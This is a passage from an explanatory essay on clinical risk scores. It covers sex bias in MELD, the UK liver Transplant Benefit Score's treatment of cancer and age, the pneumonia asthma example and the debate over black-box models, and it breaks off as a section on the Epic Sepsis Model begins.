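Women have less muscle than men on average, so they produce less creatinine. A woman with the same creatinine result as a man therefore usually has worse kidney function, but MELD gives them the same points. *Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation* reports German data on transplant recipients who were not on dialysis. The women had lower creatinine than the men (0.94 against 1.04), although their kidneys filtered less blood (52 against 69 millilitres a minute). Correcting the women's creatinine for sex raised it to 1.19. MELD counts any result below 1 as 1, so this correction would add 9.57 × ln(1.19), or about 1.7 points. For some women the shortfall is as much as 2.4 points, according to *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*.

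A patient who scores a couple of points lower can be many places further down a crowded list. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites large studies in which women had 30% higher odds than men of dying on the list and a 10% higher risk of removal because they had become too sick for surgery. Papers disagree about how much of this MELD caused. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* states that the disparities did not exist before MELD. But the *Validation* paper puts women's transplant rate 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards, which suggests that MELD widened an existing gap.

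The American network has revised the score twice. In 2016 it added blood sodium, which tends to be low in advanced liver disease. In July 2023 it adopted MELD 3.0, which adds albumin (a protein the liver makes), gives women 1.3 extra points and treats creatinine above 3.0 as 3.0. New interaction terms make the effect of bilirubin depend on sodium and the effect of creatinine depend on albumin. Europeans removed the point for female sex from CHA2DS2-VASc at about the same time. The two changes are compatible because being female seems to have become a weaker sign of stroke risk, while MELD's extra points correct for a blood test that understates women's illness.

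*From MASLD to MELD 3.0* reports a c-statistic of 0.869 for MELD 3.0, barely above the 0.862 for the version with sodium. But the new formula moved 8.8% of the patients who had died waiting into a higher category, and most of those moved were women. A c-statistic for the whole list is therefore a poor way to detect unfairness to one group.

It is not yet clear that MELD 3.0 has saved women's lives. *Sex-based survival disparities persist* found that, after the change, both men and women on the list had a lower average chance of surviving 180 days than before. Since survival fell for men too, something other than the points for sex was probably involved, such as sicker patients joining the list.

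Outsiders could find and measure all these faults because the formula is public and uses only a few routine tests. Anyone with transplant records can recalculate every patient's score, change one item and see how the ranking shifts. *Use of rapid Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) increases*, for instance, tested whether patients whose scores rise quickly should get extra points, using 70,500 American registrations. But having a public formula did not lead to quick repairs, and women waited 21 years for a correction.

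MELD also doesn't account for cancer. A patient with a liver tumour may have fairly normal blood tests and still need a transplant before the tumour spreads. American rules therefore give such patients an exception score. Most exception scores start from the median MELD score of recent transplant recipients, which HRSA's *Updated Median MELD at Transplant Scores in Effect March 25* (2026) lists for each donor hospital. This is crude, but people can see how much priority cancer patients get and argue about it. Britain instead tried to work out their priority from data.

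### Britain's ranking by benefit

Before 2018, British liver transplant hospitals chose most recipients from their own waiting lists. Doctors judged severity with UKELD, a score like MELD that British researchers had derived from patients on the UK list. In November 2013, a working group at NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began looking for a national system. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group's task was to find the method that gave the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it.

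The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes three ways to rank patients. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, as MELD does. Ranking by utility gives priority to those who will live longest after the operation. Ranking by benefit combines the two by estimating how much life the transplant would add. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that, in computer simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the most years of life overall. The working group recommended it in 2014, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began in March 2018.

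The score is a subtraction:

Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver - expected days alive without a transplant

The calculation covers only the next five years, so neither number can exceed about 1,826 days. Each is the area under a survival curve, which shows the share of similar patients still alive on each day. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and the surgeon may decline it.

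The scheme covers livers from brain-dead donors. If a donor died because the heart stopped, the liver goes to the nearest transplant centre, and the doctors there choose the recipient. The most urgent cases, most children and patients with some rarer conditions also follow different rules.

### Why a tumour seemed to lengthen life

*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) tested the score on simulated patients with chronic liver disease. Adding liver cancer and leaving everything else the same raised a patient's predicted survival without a transplant by a factor of about 2.1 for a small tumour and 1.5 for a large one. This lowered the patient's chance of being offered a liver.

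In practice, patients with cancer rarely received a liver through the score during the scheme's first three years, excluding its suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients without cancer to leave the list because they died or became too ill for a transplant (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

The fault arose because the developers fitted separate regressions to data on patients with and without cancer. Many cancer patients join the list because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well. The cancer model's reference patient has blood tests that give a MELD score of about 9, compared with 15 for the other model's reference patient. Each model could give reasonable predictions for typical patients in its own group, but nothing made their predictions consistent for the same person with and without a tumour. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues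 observe in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that this was hard to see in the regression coefficients and only became clear with simulated patients.

The transplant service's own statisticians had found signs of the problem. In November 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* reported simulations of several versions of the score on 1,194 registrations from 2018–2019. The results depended heavily on which year's patient data were used for the baseline survival curve.

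| Version of the score | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Estimated deaths and removals |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced in 2018 | 5% | 49 |
| Newer data, earliest year as baseline | 3% | 51 |
| Newer data, latest year as baseline | 21% | 45 |
| Recommended revision | 15% | 48 |

Cancer patients made up 21% of the list and received 12% of the livers. Changing only the baseline year, with the same newer data, raised the share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 3% to 21%. No doctor or patient would have thought to ask about that setting. The estimated total of deaths and removals barely changed, so anyone who judged the score by that total could have missed the problem.

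The statisticians also found that very few people died on the list more than two years after registration, because by then nearly everyone had received a transplant, died or left it. For the revision they replaced the baseline curves with ones based on published death rates, which doctors found more believable. The service updated the score in October 2022, five months before the letter by Attia and colleagues appeared.

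Transplant doctors in Leeds and London defended the score in a reply, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023). According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, the doctors argued that younger people with cancer have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could be a good reason to give some cancer patients lower priority, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should make the same patient live longer without treatment.

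### Why younger patients lost priority

The five-year limit makes the Transplant Benefit Score favour older patients, although a score based on extra life might be expected to favour the young. Suppose a 65-year-old would live for 1 year without a transplant and 15 with one, and a 30-year-old for 3 years without and 35 with. The transplant would give the older patient 14 more years and the younger one 32. If only the first five years count, the gains are 4 years for the older patient and 2 for the younger, so the older patient ranks higher.

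Researchers measured the effect in 2024 by calculating scores from the ages and blood tests of patients assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit, using made-up but representative values for the other inputs. The two age groups had equally severe disease, with a median MELD score of 16 in both.

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
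| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Nearly all the difference comes from the first row. Predicted survival after a transplant is almost the same in both groups because most patients reach the limit. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Liver Transplantation 2024/2025*, 83% of adults are alive five years after a first non-emergency transplant. The Edinburgh figures support Narayanan and colleagues' conclusion that the score mostly measures need, although the service chose it to take account of benefit as well.

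Narayanan and colleagues accept that younger patients survive longer without a transplant. They are probably right, but the size of the difference is uncertain. An average of 861 days depends heavily on what happens after the second year, when the statisticians had data on almost no deaths. People who receive a transplant also stop providing information about survival without one, and if doctors choose the sickest first, the data from those left on the list will make waiting look safer than it is. The 2022 revision filled the gap with another assumption, that short-term death rates continue for five years.

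The developers chose a five-year limit because they had data for that long. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people. BBC News later found that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. Before 2018 the gap had been about 40 days, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*.

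In the Edinburgh analysis, many younger patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer, but only with a UKELD above 60, which is very severe disease. Some older patients reached it with a UKELD below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, therefore seems to have slightly overstated the problem in telling the Financial Times that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority however ill they were. Younger people also get livers that surgeons have declined for others. In the service's 2018–2019 data, 51% of listed patients aged 17 to 29 received one of the livers studied, compared with 38% of those in their forties and 55% of those in their sixties.

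Correcting the score's treatment of cancer patients was likely to put young patients at a greater disadvantage. Cancer patients tend to be older, and in the simulation of the recommended revision, people under 50 received 135 livers, compared with the 163 they actually received. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether the developers missed how severe the age bias was. The 2021 paper shows that the statisticians at least knew their revision would send more livers to older patients. They recommended it anyway, accepting this shift as a consequence of treating cancer patients more fairly.

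### Did the scheme save lives?

The transplant service has answered its critics mainly by arguing that the system saves lives. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, report that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplantation did not get worse. They add that the service investigates signs that the score disadvantages some patients.

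The results over a longer period are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, reports that the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the three years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Survival a year after transplantation has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the higher figures do not prove that the benefit has gone. It is also hard to credit the early fall to the score alone, because Britain moved from local lists to a national one on the day the score was introduced.

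Even if the scheme saves lives overall, that does not answer the complaint about age. A system can reduce total deaths while making one group wait longer than it should, and the five-year limit leaves out most of what a young patient loses.

### Faults of design

The Transplant Benefit Score is a set of survival regressions, not a neural network. Its two best-known faults came from what the developers chose to predict and how they joined two models. A neural network trained on the same five-year outcome would probably also have put older patients first.

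The score was still a black box to most of the people who depended on it, because it was complex, with 28 inputs. Outsiders knew enough to build a working copy, so it was not secret in the way a company's model can be. The Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues recount, followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a score would decide her place. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would not understand. She learned how the score treated people her age from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who also co-wrote the cancer letter. She could change the inputs and watch the result without following the regressions.

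Complexity also made the system harder to run. When the service updated its kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019, it accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change altered how many patients appeared in the rankings.

MELD has only three inputs and still put women at a disadvantage for two decades, so a simple score is not necessarily fairer. MELD and the Transplant Benefit Score differ in their goals and their handling of cancer as well as in their number of inputs, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of simplicity. MELD's faults were easier to trace once people looked for them. Its bias against women came from one blood test, while the British statisticians had to run 14 simulations to choose a fix for the Transplant Benefit Score.

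### The review and the scheme in 2026

The service began a formal review, and in April 2025 seven patient organisations sent it a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked the service to publish the calculation in an understandable form, have it peer reviewed, reconsider the weight given to age and include quality of life. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, described secretly planning suicide after a couple of years on the waiting list.

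PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. *NLOS*, its September 2025 response to the draft report, sets out the main recommendations. The reviewers proposed a simpler score based on need that would add quality of life and other clinical facts to UKELD. The score would no longer use unadjusted age. Patients with cancer and some rarer conditions would get standard exception points, anyone could calculate a score with a public tool, and patients could appeal.

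This would bring Britain much closer to the American system. Since the present score already measures mostly need, giving up on benefit may be a smaller loss than it appears. Someone will still have to decide how many points a tumour or years of severe itching should be worth in the new score, but the decision will be easier to see.

The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that Ian Rowe, apparently the co-author of the 2023 cancer letter, and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting it into practice. In 2026 the service's website still described the Transplant Benefit Score as its way of matching livers to patients. PSC Support complains that the service had not made some agreed changes after more than five years. The charity wants individual centres to keep control of the livers outside the national ranking until a new system has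 proved fair, because doctors have used those livers to help patients who wait longest under the score.

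## The pneumonia models: must a model be understood or only tested?

Outsiders found the faults in the British liver score by running simulated patients through a working copy of it. In the best-known story about black boxes in medicine (here, models too complex to follow), researchers came to distrust a neural network without examining it. They distrusted it because a second, readable model they had trained to do the same job had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Both sides in the argument over black boxes use this story, although the account in the papers from the time is less clear-cut.

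### Eight methods, nearly the same result

In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home. People with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home, and hospital treatment cost about 20 times as much. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers built eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a logistic regression, a neural network with about 600 weights and a large set of if-then rules.

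For each model, the researchers looked at the patients it ranked as safest and counted how many had died. Among the 30% ranked safest by each model, fewer than 1.5% had died. The network was among the best, but the eight error rates were always within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues estimated that it would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to show a reliable difference between the regression and any one of the other models. They also noted that it is hard to see what a trained neural network has learned, or to add medical knowledge that the data lack.

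The network had a clearer lead on a second dataset. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used data on 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. They predicted "dire outcomes", meaning death, a severe complication or admission to intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. The best network had a c-statistic of 0.863, compared with 0.774 for the logistic regression.

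That gap is a poor measure of what a hospital gives up by choosing a readable model. The same regression method had scored about 0.83 when trained on fewer patients, and the researchers suspected the way they chose its variables had caused the drop. The if-then rules scored 0.851, not significantly worse than the network's score.

### The asthma rule

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how the program learned its rules. A typical rule classed patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The researchers hoped for a model simple enough for a doctor to work through on paper.

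*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the pneumonia datasets the program also learned that a history of asthma means a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did better than the average patient. But the researchers wanted to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed, and a model that rated asthmatic patients as low risk might have denied them the hospital care that was saving them.

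Rich Caruana, who had worked on the networks, and colleagues say that the team assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. The team could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get extra care, and a network might then advise keeping them at home. The team decided to take only readable models, such as logistic regression, into a clinical trial. The regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

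This account dates from two decades later, and neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper reports the asthma rule. The rejection also wasn't final. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, recommends a neural network and estimates that it could save American hospitals about $1.5 billion a year, though it says an experiment would have to confirm this. The pattern is well established, because the 2015 study found it again in the data from the 78 hospitals. The explanation is plausible, but Caruana and colleagues don't say how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care.

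### The Pneumonia Severity Index

Doctors got a points score called the Pneumonia Severity Index, introduced in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997). Michael Fine, a member of the same group, led its development. The index was derived from 14,199 hospital patients in the same American database that the machine learning researchers used. It uses 20 items, including age, other illnesses, vital signs and blood tests, to sort patients into five classes.

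Young patients with none of the main warning signs go into class I. Everyone else gets points, starting with one for each year of age (less ten for women). A 65-year-old man with low blood sodium (20 points) and fluid around the lung (10) scores 95. MSD Manuals' *Risk Stratification for Community-Acquired Pneumonia (the Pneumonia Severity Index)* advises treatment at home up to 90 points and admission above that, so he should go to hospital. Without the fluid he would score 85 and could stay at home.

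*The Pneumonia Severity Index* (Aujesky and Fine, 2008) reports the share of patients in each risk class who died within 30 days, in the original data and in two validation samples.

| Class | Original data (14,199 inpatients) | Pennsylvania hospitals (38,039 inpatients) | Five North American centres (2,287 inpatients and outpatients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| II (up to 70 points) | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
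| III (71 to 90) | 2.8% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| IV (91 to 130) | 8.5% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| V (over 130) | 31.1% | 29.2% | 27.0% |

These are strong results, and researchers then tested what happens when doctors use the index, which has been done for few scores in this field. In a trial at 19 Canadian emergency departments, hospitals that used the index treated 69% of low-risk patients at home, compared with 51% at the other hospitals, with no significant difference in deaths or readmissions. In Spain, researchers randomly assigned 224 patients in classes II and III to treatment at home or in hospital and again found no significant difference in deaths. With only one to three deaths expected in each group, that trial could not have detected a modest increase. In a non-randomised study at one American hospital, 9% of the patients sent home later had to be admitted, compared with none before the hospital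 began using the index.

The predicted risks have drifted from actual death rates, as EuroSCORE's did. *Prohormones for prediction of adverse medical outcome in community-acquired pneumonia* reports 50 deaths among 925 patients, while the predicted risks add up to about 80 expected deaths, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.63. The ranking held up, with only one death among the 423 patients in the three lowest classes. But their low risk of death did not mean an equally low risk of getting worse, as 30 of them had serious complications.

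The index has no item for asthma, so an otherwise healthy 30-year-old with asthma can fall in class I, where the advice is home treatment. Leaving asthma out is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which is one of the repairs Caruana and colleagues suggest for the asthma problem. The doctor still has to notice that this patient needs more care.

Doctors can do that because they can see what the index counts. Aujesky and Fine give the example of an otherwise healthy 25-year-old with dangerously low blood pressure and a racing pulse. The index puts this patient in class II, but they expect a doctor would hardly ever send the patient home. MSD Manuals notes that many clinicians admit anyone with low blood oxygen, which adds just 10 points to the index score.

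*Risk Prediction Models for Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, a systematic review, found no convincing evidence that any other model ranks patients better than this index or CURB-65, a simpler five-item score.

### A readable model with curves

By 2015 the choice was no longer between a regression with fixed weights and a network nobody could read. Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. Like a logistic regression, it adds up contributions to the log odds of death, but each contribution can follow a curve:

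log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + ... + f(age, cancer) + ...

Each f is a graph that the computer learns from the data. A term that covers two facts at once can be drawn as a coloured map. The model had 46 single terms and 10 paired terms, chosen from 1,035 possible pairs. The curve for age is flat at about -0.27 up to age 50 and reaches +0.35 at 86. The difference of 0.62 means that, other things being equal, an 86-year-old's odds of dying are about 1.9 times those of a 40-year-old.

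| Model | c-statistic |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single terms only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The readable model was the best of the five, though the differences are all small. The comparison doesn't include the older network, but Caruana and colleagues say it had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put it roughly level with the additive model.

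The graphs showed the asthma pattern at once. They also showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease appeared to lower risk, perhaps because these patients get treatment earlier or more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule learner of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the network had probably learned both patterns. A readable model can therefore reveal a problem in the data that a black box has also learned, but finding nothing odd in the readable model does not show that the black box is free of such problems.

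The heart rate graph had no data between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the database recorded every normal or missing value as zero. Caruana and colleagues describe this coding as a surprise they found through the graph. They could also have learned of it from the 1997 paper, which explained it in a note under its list of variables.

An expert can easily set the asthma term to zero or redraw its graph so that asthma raises risk, but nobody can estimate the right value from these data because they contain no asthmatic patients who stayed at home. Deleting asthma from the inputs and retraining the model might not work either. The inputs include wheezing, which many asthmatic patients have, and retraining could shift some of the misleading reduction in risk to that term.

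### Would an accuracy test have caught it?

An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the asthma problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and that 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records predicts a 5% risk for them. In a test on 1,000 asthmatic patients from the same hospitals, it predicts 50 deaths and 50 occur. If an expert corrects the model to 20%, it predicts 200 deaths, 50 occur, and the observed-to-expected ratio falls to 0.25. The dangerous version therefore scores better than the repaired one. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the model's high accuracy on the test set comes partly from predictions like this.

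Validation at other hospitals would not help much if doctors there also send asthmatic patients to intensive care. The model estimates how likely a patient is to die under usual care, but the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to die if sent home. Both early papers note this difference. Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, an assumption that fails for patients with asthma.

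The 2005 paper relied on a similar assumption. The network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, and only five of these had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and the researchers assumed that they would have done just as well at home. The choice of outcome may have reduced this problem, because an asthmatic patient who went to intensive care with respiratory failure counted as having a dire outcome even if the treatment worked.

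A randomised trial is the right kind of test, and in 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed one in which some doctors would have the model and others would not. But even a trial could miss the asthma problem. A trial might have 1,000 low-risk patients in each group, 10 of whom would normally die. If the model led doctors to send home 25 asthmatic patients whom they would otherwise have put in intensive care, the invented risks above imply about four extra deaths. A difference of 14 deaths to 10 could easily be due to chance, and the trial would have harmed the patients it was meant to protect.

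A simpler test would have worked on the network itself. Researchers could have taken real patients' data, switched asthma from "no" to "yes", left everything else unchanged and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Attia and colleagues did this with liver cancer. Caruana and colleagues worried about patterns nobody would think to look for, but with 46 inputs a computer can change each one in turn and list the results for a doctor to review. Testing pairs of inputs takes more work, and the method gives misleading results when two inputs nearly always change together. It would be of little use for an image with a million pixels, but it would let researchers check a model like this one without having to either understand the network's inner workings or trust it blindly.

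The asthma example may also be less frightening than it sounds. The pattern arose because doctors already treated asthmatic patients as high risk, and many would presumably have ignored a model that rated these patients as low risk. The danger is greater if a hospital uses the model to make decisions without a doctor, or if doctors don't know what causes the pattern. Chest pain may be an example of the second case, if it lowers risk because it brings people to hospital sooner.

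### Rudin's case for readable models

The best-known argument for avoiding black boxes is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. She argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, contrary to common belief. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and blood tests, many models tend to predict about equally well, and she argues that at least one of them is likely to be simple. Rudin also objects to the common compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second program to explain its outputs. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong, and the user can't tell when.

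The pneumonia results support the first part of this argument well. All eight models from 1997 performed nearly equally, and the readable model performed best in 2015. The heart surgery studies also found only small gains from complex models, although tree-based models had a real advantage in ranking. The argument is weaker for X-rays and other images, where individual inputs mean nothing by themselves. Rudin and others have built networks that compare parts of a new image with known examples, but a doctor still has to judge whether the similarity the network found is the relevant one.

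Being able to read a model may not help people catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked several thousand online participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see its simple formula were worse at noticing its large mistakes than those who saw only its output, possibly because they had too much to look at. The participants were not doctors, and they had far less time to study the model than the pneumonia researchers, who had weeks to study theirs. Readability may therefore be more useful to the people who check a model before its release than to a doctor with a patient waiting.

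### London's reply

The philosopher Alex London gave the main reply in 2019, arguing that the pneumonia network was right. Asthmatic patients did have a lower risk of death under standard care, and a model that captures this could help a hospital find the patients whom standard care is failing. The mistake was to expect the model to predict what would happen without that care. London adds that the same problem applies beyond asthma, since every patient's outcome depends on treatment that the data don't record. Correcting the weight for asthma therefore leaves the other weights open to the same doubt.

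London also points out that doctors rely on many treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons used to remove the whole breast and the surrounding tissue because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, but trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" because any loss of accuracy harms patients.

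The comparison with drugs is fair, but most models don't meet the standard it sets. Researchers tested lithium by giving it to some patients and not to others. They had only shown that the pneumonia network could predict deaths in old records, which for a drug would be like knowing that people who happened to take it did well. London accepts this, and wants hospitals to restrict each model to the exact task for which it has proved accurate and to compare it with standard care in prospective trials before they adopt it. His rule would also have barred hospitals from using the pneumonia network to decide whom to send home.

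London and Caruana agree about the network but disagree about how the team should have recognised the problem. London argues that anyone could have seen it from the data, which covered only hospital patients. The researchers did see it, but they went ahead because no better data existed and the assumption seemed reasonable for patients at very low risk. By Caruana's account, a specific rule about asthma stopped them when a general caution had not. The best argument for reading a model seems to be that doing so turns a vague doubt about the data into a claim that a doctor can recognise as dangerous.

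London is also right that readability carries a risk, because people who can see the graphs may think they show causes. The age curve jumps at 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues wonder whether retirement explains the first jump and a change in how doctors treat the very old explains the second. They warn that either jump could also be an accident of the data.

### Trust based on reliability

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma give London's side a more general theory. They hold that we are justified in believing a model's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation. As signs of reliability, they list formal checks and validation, robustness when conditions change, expert knowledge, and a history of successes and failures in use. Doctors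 have come to trust the older scores in a similar way, though they could derive few of them themselves.

The pneumonia network would have met most of the criteria on that list. It passed validation on patients held back from training, its results held up when Cooper and colleagues redrew the training and test sets ten more times, and clinical experts had chosen its inputs. It lacked only a history of use, which no new model has. It would still have been unsafe for deciding who could stay at home. The theory can accommodate this if a model counts as reliable only for a particular question, but then the main difficulty is finding out whether that question matches the decision. Durán and Jongsma themselves say that a reliable result is not enough to justify acting on it, and that doctors must still consider what is best for the patient.

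Carissa Véliz and colleagues replied the same year in *We Might Be Afraid of Black-Box Algorithms*. They find some of the argument convincing but still see reasons for fear. Two common worries are that a black box can hide bias and that it makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake. The liver scores show why the first worry is serious. "Trustworthy most of the time" describes an average, and MELD ranked patients well on average while putting women at a disadvantage. But MELD's formula was public and simple, and the bias came to light through a comparison of results for men and women. Researchers can make the same comparison with a black box if they have access to it.

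Joshua Hatherley and colleagues turn London's phrase "lethal prejudice" against him in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They argue that a model helps patients only through what doctors do with its output. If doctors ignore or misunderstand a black box, a slightly less accurate model that they understand may save more lives, and insisting on the most accurate one would be the lethal prejudice. This is a good argument against choosing models by their c-statistics alone, but it depends on whether doctors in fact make better decisions when they can see a model's reasons.

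### What clinicians do with explanations

The experiments so far give that claim little support. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For some cases the clinicians also saw an AI model's output, and a randomly chosen group saw an explanation with it, a chest X-ray with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted. Some of the models were deliberately biased. One, for example, tended to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients.

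| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | -11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | -9.1 points |

The biased models' explanations highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the bias. Showing the explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true benefit could be zero. The clinicians worked online without real patients, and may have taken less care than they would on a ward. The study also tested the kind of added explanation that Rudin criticises, so its results are not evidence against models that are readable from the start.

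Later experiments support the same conclusion. Prinster and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. Some saw the suspicious area marked, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, the physicians who saw the marked area were right 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the others. When it was wrong, the two groups were right only 24% and 26% of the time. Chanda and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on more than 100 dermatologists looking for melanoma, a skin cancer. Adding explanations to the AI's advice made the doctors more confident and more trusting but not significantly more accurate, which is not obviously an improvement.

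These studies measure single decisions in artificial conditions. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and doctors who had used a machine learning model, CARES-ML, in their daily work. Singapore General Hospital has used the model routinely since 2023 to predict death within 30 days of surgery and intensive care stays of more than 24 hours. The staff found it promising for doubtful cases but thought it added little in ordinary ones, where its output mostly matched what they already believed. Many of their complaints were practical. The model gave no guidance on what to do about a high risk, the screens were awkward, training was uneven, and it was unclear who should act.

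They trusted the model itself less because they could not see clearly what information went into it and because, at the time, they had little evidence that using it improved patients' outcomes. The first is the sort of complaint Hatherley and colleagues would expect, and the second reflects London's concern. Interviews at one hospital can't show which mattered more. But the first may be fairly easy to fix, because a hospital can show staff which facts a model used for a patient without making the whole calculation readable. Addressing the second requires a study of patients' outcomes.

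## The Epic Sepsis Model: wide use before independent testing

According to Rich Caruana, the pneumonia researchers kept their neural networks out of a clinical trial because they did not know what the networks had learned. Hospitals were less cautious with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it when researchers published what they described as its first independent test.

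At least 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early, but the first signs of sepsis, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, are common in many other illnesses. Each hour of delay lowers survival by up to 8%, according to CIDRAP, while Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 4% rise in mortality. By either estimate, a few hours' warning would be valuable if the doctor did not already suspect sepsis.

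Epic Systems sells electronic health records, and 56% of American hospitals and health systems use its software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The software came with the sepsis model and a more general warning score, the Epic Deterioration Index. The sepsis model calculates a new score every 15 minutes from data that staff enter anyway, so a hospital can switch it on without buying equipment or collecting new data. Hospitals also had reason to want it, because guidelines strongly recommend screening patients for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which ran hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

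### A simple model kept private

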